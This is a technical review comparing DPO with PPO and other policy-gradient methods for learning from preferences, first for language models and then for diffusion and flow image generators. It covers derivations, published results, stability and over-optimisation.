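In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same labelled pairs. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on five datasets with at most 60,908 pairs each. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the pairs and reused the dataset's prompts. The table gives average scores over six groups of tests, including reasoning, coding, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

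| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered much more, as DPO's best and worst results were 6.3 points apart. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average advantage of 2.3 points on safety came from Chatbot Arena, where the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average.

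Further experiments varied parts of the pipeline that DPO doesn't have:

- **Reward-model size.** Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one raised PPO's overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly through better grade-school maths. When the reward models instead picked the best of 16 responses from the starting model, the gain over that model grew from 5.8 to 10.3 points. PPO therefore captured little of the larger model's better judgement.
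- **Extra prompts.** Training on maths prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised maths accuracy from 46% to 62%. Mixing maths and coding prompts into the general set didn't improve the overall score.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO with a reward model of the same size. The larger reward model raised PPO's score to 65.8, but adding the mixed prompts lowered it to 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3. Ivison and colleagues state in one passage that DPO did better on Llama 3, but these scores contradict it.

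Both methods used the same preference labels, but PPO took much more computing time. DPO took nine hours on UltraFeedback, while PPO took three days plus about ten hours for the reward model. Generating new responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Given how much the dataset mattered, a developer might get better results by using DPO and putting the saved resources into better preference data.

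*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares the two methods on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using similar amounts of data for each method. Each method's hyperparameters are the same at every model size, though the paper acknowledges that they may not suit every size. The test has 200 maths questions, so if two models scored about 80% and their errors were unrelated, their scores would need to differ by about eight percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

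### Final scores and failed runs

A higher final score doesn't show that training is more stable. Measuring stability requires running each method with several random seeds and reporting how often runs fail and how widely their scores vary. The main comparisons by Rafailov et al., Xu et al. and Ivison et al. don't do this for both methods.

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO sometimes collapsed when training continued past one pass over the prompts, and that taking several passes over each batch of responses also destabilised it. Increasing the batch from 64 to 512 prompts made some responses slightly stale and severely destabilised training. The value function wasn't learning quickly enough to give a reliable baseline. Recomputing its predictions and the token probabilities before each update fixed the problem. The larger batches then cut training from 60 hours to 12 but lowered performance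 by 0.6 points.

They don't say how many runs failed, and their significance test compares datasets rather than seeds. They also report two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what they describe as the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback. That 0.5-point difference is close to PPO's average lead over DPO.

Checkpoint selection can also hide instability. Xu and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation score, so a later collapse wouldn't appear in their results. The most complete failure they report came from DPO, which produced meaningless code on the contest problems after one pass through the data.

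Whether a training run looks stable also depends on which test is used. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model with PPO for three passes over the data, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. But its ability to follow checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count, peaked after half a pass, and its performance on grade-school maths peaked after one.

### Why both routes can lead to the same policy

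In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues ask why training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it should work better than maximising preference likelihood directly, when the reward model adds no human information. They first prove that the two methods give the same policy under idealised assumptions.

The simplest version has no reference policy, and β = 1. The direct method fits the Bradley–Terry model using log π(y|x) as the reward, while the two-stage method fits a separate reward r(x, y). If both methods can express exactly the same reward functions, they minimise the same loss over the same set. They therefore find the same function, so r̂ = log π̂, where π̂ is the direct method's policy. The second stage then maximises reward plus entropy:

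$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y|x)\big]+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi)$$

The maximum is at π = π̂, so reinforcement learning on this reward recovers the policy that the direct method already found.

With a reference policy, both methods give a policy proportional to π_ref × π̂. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, π̂ is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). Multiplying by the reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rescaling gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which is the DPO optimum found earlier.

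The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The reward class and the policy class represent the same reward functions.
- Each stage reaches its exact optimum.
- With a reference policy, the policy class contains the best unrestricted policies for the direct losses with and without that reference.

The two routes have the same optima even when data is limited, coverage is poor or raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because both fit the same labels with the same loss. If poor coverage leaves many policies tied for the lowest loss, all of them are optimal under both routes, but training could still lead to a different one in each.

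Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of SPIN, a method that treats example answers as preferred and the policy's own samples as rejected. With a linear loss, the samples contribute zero gradient on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias a policy gradient. The expected update is then the same as in supervised fine-tuning, even though SPIN also requires generating samples.

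### One optimiser, two sources of data

To see where the theorem breaks down, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both routes, which removes the differences between DPO and PPO as optimisers. Offline DPO trained on the recorded human preferences. For the online route, they did the following:

1. They fitted a reward model to the same preferences, starting from the same supervised fine-tuned model as the policy.
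2. They sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting policy.
3. They ranked the summaries with the reward model.
4. They trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries.

Swamy and colleagues generated all the summaries in one batch before training, so the samples came from the current policy only at the start. The two methods used the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. They tuned offline DPO extensively, and its scores were well above those in earlier work.

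GPT-4o compared the results on 600 test posts, with three random seeds for each method. Online DPO did better at every model size, and its win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher as the amount of preference data varied. Running online DPO after offline DPO also improved the policy without new human labels, but a second pass of offline DPO didn't have the same benefit.

The extra online round also improved the policy on an objective that combines the likelihood of the data with a KL penalty. If the theorem's assumptions held, offline training would already have reached the optimum, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. Exact optimisation is an obvious candidate, but the two classes may also differ, even though both models are built from the same network.

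These experiments show an advantage for a reward model combined with samples from the policy. They don't show whether policy gradients are better or more stable than DPO, because no run used a policy gradient.

### Five explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations for the gap and conclude that none accounts for all of it:

| Explanation | Evidence that it is incomplete |
|---|---|
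| Samples from the policy are valuable in themselves | A reward model fitted to the old preferences labels them, so they add no human information |
| Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy | Both routes used the same regularisation, and an added KL penalty didn't close the gap in earlier work |
| Extra samples make the search for a good policy easier | Nearly tripling the amount of online data barely changed the win rate |
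| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved an offline DPO policy when all the recorded summaries came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves open |

The case against the first explanation is mainly theoretical. Redundant samples can still help an imperfect optimiser by exposing the current policy's mistakes. The first explanation also has some support from the single-model experiment, in which the supervised fine-tuned policy generated the summaries and GPT-4o labelled them. Online DPO starting from that same policy only matched offline DPO, so the online advantage disappeared when the recorded pairs already contained the policy's own responses. However, a further online round after offline DPO still helped.

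To test whether separate reward models generalise better, Swamy and colleagues compared three rewards built from the same starting model. A separate reward model classified held-out preferences most accurately, followed by a reward based on log-probabilities without a reference policy, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when they used each reward to choose the best of many sampled summaries. The methods therefore do differ in how well they generalise, but this difference still needs an explanation.

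### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

Their proposed cause is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In a maze, for example, it is easier to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to work out which way to turn at every junction.

If preferences follow a simple reward, a reward model may need fewer comparisons to learn it than a policy needs to learn the corresponding behavior. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. The reward model could have this advantage even when both networks have the same capacity, since large networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that a direct method restricted to the same smaller set of policies would match two-stage RLHF, provided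 that the relevant classes contain both solutions. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction other than fitting the reward first.

Three experiments support the idea. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a complicated function. The other two tested tasks where checking should be no easier than writing:

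- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, the policy has little to plan. Online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by only about one percentage point.
- **Word overlap.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human summary's wording appears in the same order. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human one, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

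Both results have other possible explanations. The two-word summaries were limited to five tokens, so the recorded pairs could cover far more of the possible responses than usual, which could also explain the smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the prompt didn't include the human summary, so the reward model may have predicted the score poorly. An inaccurate reward model would remove the online advantage whether or not writing is harder than checking.

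The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with unlimited data, but the gap stayed roughly constant over the amounts of data tested. Swamy and colleagues reply that summarisation may need far more data than the dataset contains, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested.

In the route-finding experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues, the implicit reward model could rank routes without being able to generate one, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Learning to judge answers through a policy's probabilities therefore doesn't always require learning to write good ones. The generation–verification gap may still contribute to the difference on summaries, particularly with limited data, but the Pythia experiments don't separate its effect from those of coverage and generalisation.

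Swamy and colleagues expect online methods to have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning. PPO's lead on programming contests is consistent with this expectation, but its test-case rewards and longer training could also explain it.

### Recipes that combine the methods

Developers can use both methods in sequence. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO and ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the response, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution, so no reward model is needed to score it.

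*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises what the last two stages contribute:

| Stage | Training data | Main reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | About 1 million preference pairs, with responses from the policy | Much better results on chat benchmarks, with some gains in other skills |
| RLVR | About 10,000 prompts with checkable answers | Better core skills such as maths, while overall performance holds steady |

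The last stage starts from the best DPO models, which should reduce the risk of vanishing gradients. The recipe also trains a reward model on the same preferences as DPO. The final RLVR runs initialize the value function with that model's weights.

At 8 billion parameters, RLVR improved on the DPO starting point on two maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The developers evaluated the model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval together. Choosing a checkpoint this way tends to inflate the gains on MATH and IFEval, so the GSM8K improvement is more reliable evidence.

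The recipe doesn't show which objective is better for learning from preferences. DPO is trained on comparisons and RLVR on checked answers, so each stage has information the other lacks. A direct test would start from the same DPO model and compare another round of DPO with a policy gradient, using the same prompts, checker and amount of compute.

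## Diffusion and flow models

A language model can compute the exact probability of a response by multiplying its token probabilities. For most image generators, computing the exact probability of an image takes a lot of computation, so a method that maximises the likelihood of preferences has to approximate that likelihood first.

A *diffusion model* generates an image step by step, starting from pure random noise. At each step a network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes some of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. Developers train the network by adding known noise to real images and having it predict that noise. A *flow model* instead learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change. In the common version, called rectified flow, training mixes an image x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the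 network learns to predict ε − x₀. Sampling follows the velocity back from t = 1 to t = 0, normally without adding fresh noise.

Write x_T for the starting noise, x₀ for the finished image and c for the prompt. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless chains of noisier images, so the image's probability (strictly, its density) is an integral over all of them:

$$\pi(x_0|c)=\int \pi(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\;dx_{1:T}$$

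A flow has only one path to each image, but the image's density also depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around that path. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowCPO* that computing this density requires solving the flow's differential equation, which takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. DPO would need four such densities for every preference pair.

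The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents DPO as a more stable method that "reaches the same goal" as RLHF, then extends it to diffusion models. This extension needs approximations that DPO for language models does not.

### Deriving Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, the standard extension of DPO to diffusion models. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's main steps.

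The first step defines the reward on the whole denoising chain, written x₀:T, and compares whole chains in the KL penalty too. The probability of a chain is easy to compute because it is a product of Gaussian steps. The DPO derivation then goes through as before and gives

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{chains}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w_{0:T}|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}|c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l_{0:T}|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}|c)}\right]\right)\right]$$

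The inner average runs over the chains by which the policy could have reached the two images.

The second step moves this average outside the logistic function. Each log ratio is a sum over T steps, and developers would like to sample one random step instead of computing them all. They cannot do so while the average is inside, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Since −log σ curves upwards, Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound:

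$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb E[h]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma(h)\big]$$

Training minimises the right-hand side.

The third step deals with the chains themselves. The dataset contains only finished images, and sampling the chains that could have led to a given image is intractable. Diffusion-DPO replaces them with the noising process, which simply adds fresh noise to the finished image. The Gaussian formulas then turn the log ratios into squared errors. Let e_θ(x_t) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² be the policy's error in predicting the added noise, and e_ref the reference policy's error. The final loss, which *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out for a single pair, is

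$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big\{[e_\theta(x^w_t)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_t)]-[e_\theta(x^l_t)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_t)]\big\}\Big)\Big]$$

where ω_t weights the noise levels. An image now has a high implicit reward if the policy removes noise from it better than the reference policy does.

### Where exact consistency is lost

If the reward depends only on the finished image, the optimal distribution over chains gives every image the same probability as the ordinary KL-regularised optimum, so defining the reward on chains does no harm in principle. A real sampler can only approximate that distribution because it starts from a fixed noise distribution and takes Gaussian steps, but language models have realizability problems too.

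The guarantee fails when Jensen's inequality is used to move the average outside the logistic function. Suppose 73.1% of raters prefer one image to another, so the true reward gap is 1. With the average inside the function, the loss is lowest when the average implicit gap is also 1. With the average outside, the result depends on how much the gap varies between steps and noise samples, and more labels would not correct this. Suppose the gap is 1 above its average half the time and 1 below it the other half, and training can shift the average but not the spread. The bound is then lowest at an average gap of 1.24. With a spread of 3 in each direction, it is lowest at 2.86.

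The noising process adds a second error. The log-probability of a chain, averaged over noised images, gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the image, known as the *evidence lower bound*. Diffusion-DPO therefore estimates the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy from the difference between two lower bounds, which can be too high or too low. If the policy's bound is 3 below its true value and the reference policy's is 5 below, the estimated log ratio is 2 too high. This error cancels only if it is the same for both images in the pair. So even with Bradley–Terry raters, unlimited pairs and a large enough network, Diffusion-DPO is not guaranteed to reach the KL-regularised optimum.

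*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes D3PO, a variant that takes its noisy images from the model's own denoising process. This avoids the substitution but requires generating images.

The squared errors also treat the two images asymmetrically, because the policy's error on the preferred image cannot fall below zero, while its error on the rejected image can grow without limit. Suppose βTω_t = 2 and the reference policy's error is 1 on both images. An implicit gap of 5 then requires the two changes in error to differ by 2.5. Reducing the error on the preferred image can contribute at most 1, so the error on the rejected image must rise by at least 1.5. Han and colleagues identify a more extreme case in a simplified form of FlowDPO, the version of this method for flow models. Its loss subtracts the error on rejected images from the error on preferred ones, so it can fall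 without limit.

### Denoising steps as actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the probability of the finished image altogether. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), treats each denoising step as an action and gives a reward at the end:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right]$$

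Each denoising step is Gaussian, so its log-probability is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c)‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant, where μ_θ is the network's predicted mean. The policy gradient estimate is therefore unbiased, whereas the preference-likelihood loss is an approximation. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains that the Gaussian probabilities come from dividing a continuous process into finite steps, so the estimate is unbiased only for the sampler that takes those steps.

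Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to produce images that compress well, compress badly or score highly on a predictor of aesthetic ratings. They compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which trains on the model's own images with the ordinary denoising loss and gives high-reward images more weight. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks for the same number of reward evaluations. They attribute this to DDPO's use of exact probabilities for each denoising step, since the denoising loss only bounds the image's likelihood. However, the regression weights are never negative, so the methods also differ in whether they directly lower the probability of low-reward images.

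*DPOK* (2023) introduced a policy gradient similar to DDPO's at about the same time. According to Black and colleagues, DPOK added a KL penalty and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

This approach handles long chains poorly because every denoising step receives the same final reward, and the poor credit assignment adds noise, as it does with tokens. Memory is also a constraint. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a DDPO run computes gradients for at most two denoising steps because the graphics card cannot hold more, so the update ignores any other steps' effect on the reward.

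### Adding randomness to a flow

Policy gradients need the policy to try different actions, but a flow model follows a fixed path once it has its starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace the fixed path with a random one:

$$dx_t=\Big(v_t-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big)dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here v_t is the learned velocity, p_t is the distribution of noisy images at time t, and dw is random noise. The middle term cancels the spreading the noise would cause, so p_t is the same as in the original flow at every t. Each sampling step is Gaussian, so GRPO can compute its probability ratios. The match is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

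The amount of noise strongly affects training. Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)) and varied a. The reward rose slowly with a = 0.1. Training worked well with a = 0.7, and raising a to 1 brought no further benefit. Higher values added so much noise that the images were ruined, the reward fell to zero and training failed.

Too little noise slows training because it makes the gradient estimate less precise. The policy gradient shifts a step's mean in proportion to the reward times ε/σ, where ε is the random noise drawn at that step. The standard deviation of this estimate is proportional to 1/σ, so by a rough calculation, cutting σ from 0.7 to 0.1 would require about 49 times as many samples for the same precision.

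The noise level also changes how strongly a given β penalises changes in velocity. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues derive, the KL penalty at t = 0.5 for the same change in velocity is about 32 times as large when a = 0.1 as when a = 0.7. With no noise, the penalty for any change would be infinite. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) proposes a policy-optimisation method for flow models that does not need the conversion to a random path.

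Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 steps and test images in the usual 40. This made training more than four times as fast, with the same final reward. The difference in step count did little harm, unlike the mismatch between training and inference in language models, probably because the same 10-step sampler supplied both the samples and the probabilities in the gradient.

### Approximate likelihood ratios

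*Discrete flow models*, which include diffusion language models, generate discrete tokens by filling in or changing many of them at once. The probability of an output has no natural left-to-right factorisation, so methods for training these models differ mainly in how they estimate probability ratios.

*Mean-field* methods treat the tokens of an output as if they were independent. Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, instead derive the probability of each denoising step. For each token position, they average over the final tokens the model predicts there, using a few random draws. They tested both approaches on FUDOKI, a model that generates images from 576 tokens, using PickScore, a reward model fitted to people's choices between images. Two mean-field methods collapsed during training, while dFlowGRPO improved steadily.

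Long products of token ratios may have caused the collapse, and dFlowGRPO avoids them by taking the geometric mean of the 576 ratios. But one of the two mean-field methods also uses a geometric mean and still collapsed, which suggests that the likelihood approximation is the cause. All three methods used the same clipping settings, which may have suited dFlowGRPO better, and none used a KL penalty.

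A biased ratio does not always make training collapse. When dFlowGRPO uses only one random draw per position, the estimated ratio does not depend on which token the sampler chose next. Training still worked, but it took 4,100 updates to reach a PickScore of 22.47, whereas training with 24 draws reached 22.50 after 2,300 updates.

### Newer preference methods

Three methods from 2026 try to improve on Diffusion-DPO's approximations while still learning from recorded pairs.

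| Method | Main approximation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FlowCPO | A regression loss that bounds a KL divergence from above | 0.84 on GenEval against 0.81 for FlowDPO, and 0.87 on text rendering against 0.74 |
| PNAPO | A straight path between the stored noise and the image, plus Jensen's inequality | Consistent gains on FLUX.1-dev and SD3-M, with less computing than Diffusion-DPO |
| FestDPO | Densities estimated from sampled images | Higher win rates over the base models than two other preference methods |

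GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions.

In FlowCPO, Han and colleagues define one distribution of preferred images and one of rejected images, each made by reweighting the reference policy, much as in the density-ratio methods for language models. They train two linked velocity fields, one on each distribution, and add the two errors instead of subtracting one from the other, so the loss cannot fall below zero. But the target is no longer DPO's KL-regularised optimum, so this lower bound does not make Diffusion-DPO consistent.

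PNAPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps the starting noise that produced each image. Diffusion-DPO draws unrelated noise, which can give intermediate images that the model would never pass through when generating that image. Rectified flow follows nearly straight paths, so PNAPO interpolates between the stored noise and the image. Lu and colleagues argue that this gives a tighter bound.

However, the method must learn from whatever errors the reference policy makes in predicting velocity along the paths. If the paths were perfectly straight, there would be no such errors, and the squared errors would have zero gradient at the start of training, so the pairs would give the policy no initial direction. The method also depends on a reward model, which labels the 20,000 prompts' image pairs and helps set the regularisation strength for each one.

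*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to generators that produce an image in one or a few steps and often have no denoising chain. It samples images from both the policy and the reference policy, and estimates each policy's density at a recorded image from how many of its samples lie close to that image. It then uses these estimates directly in the DPO loss.

Unlike Diffusion-DPO, this method has a consistency result. In d dimensions, the loss converges to the true DPO loss as the number of samples N grows and the neighbourhood width h shrinks, provided that Nh^d also grows without limit. This condition is easy to satisfy in one dimension, where four kinds of generator came within a KL divergence of about 0.003 of the target. In 100 dimensions with h = 0.1, N would have to be far more than 10^100. For images, Lee, Sim and colleagues measure similarity in the feature space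 of a pretrained network. This makes the comparison more meaningful, but the method then estimates the density of features rather than of images. The theorem still gives little assurance at practical sample sizes.

The table includes no comparison with a policy gradient. Flow-GRPO scores higher than FlowCPO, with 0.95 on GenEval and 0.92 on text rendering, but it trained directly on the scores the tests use and generated new images throughout training. FlowCPO's experiments used fixed data and compared FlowCPO with other offline methods.

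### One form for reward-based methods

The reward-based methods have more in common than their derivations suggest. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of them minimise the same kind of squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[C_1(t)\Big(\|s_\theta-(s_{\mathrm{ref}}+g_t)\|^2+C_2(t)\,\|s_\theta-s_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2\Big)\Big]$$

Here s is the *score*, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and s_old is the score of the policy that generated the samples. The guidance g_t should point towards noisy images that lead to high rewards. Its ideal value is 1/β times the gradient of a soft average of future rewards. A language model's optimal policy depends on the same kind of average at each token.

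DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO all estimate the guidance by multiplying the noise added at a step by the final reward. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance grows as the image becomes clean. Other methods differentiate the reward, which requires a differentiable reward model. Most of these have low variance but large bias when the image is still mostly noise, because they rely on a prediction of the finished image.

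Lee, Chang and colleagues used this analysis to spend more samples on the steps where the estimate is poor. Their version reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier policy-gradient method. The common form covers methods that receive a reward, but not Diffusion-DPO. For the methods it covers, it supports the conclusion from language models that a scalar reward does not necessarily cause a particular kind of instability, because much depends on how a method estimates the update.

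### What carries over from language models

Results about raters also hold for diffusion and flow models, because they do not depend on how the policy generates its outputs. No Bradley–Terry reward can represent cyclic preferences, and a preference loss does not directly constrain images that nobody compared. The source of the pairs matters here too. FlowCPO beat the other offline methods on GenEval and text rendering when the reference policy had generated the pairs. With pairs from elsewhere, it still had the best GenEval score but did worse on several reward measures than fine-tuning on the preferred images.

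Vanishing gradients also occur in diffusion model training. In experiments by Black and colleagues, the starting model never succeeded on some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. They note that training on such a prompt alone would probably never have improved the model's results on it, and that the improvement came from learning on other prompts.

Over-optimisation is clearest in the Flow-GRPO experiments, which trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty:

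| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Image quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 |

The starting model had a quality score of 4.07. Without the penalty, training on the first two rewards damaged image quality. Training on PickScore did not, but the model then produced nearly identical images from different starting noise, and the quality score did not reflect this loss of diversity. The penalty prevented both problems but required longer training.

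The proof of a shared optimum does not apply to Diffusion-DPO, but training is still simple because it needs only one noised version of each image and no sampling.

The available comparisons favour policy gradients. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat Flow-DPO and its online variant by a large margin, and Wan and colleagues report that dFlowGRPO consistently beat online DPO. Each result comes from the developers of the winning method. Both comparisons are of final scores, so they do not show which kind of training fails less often.
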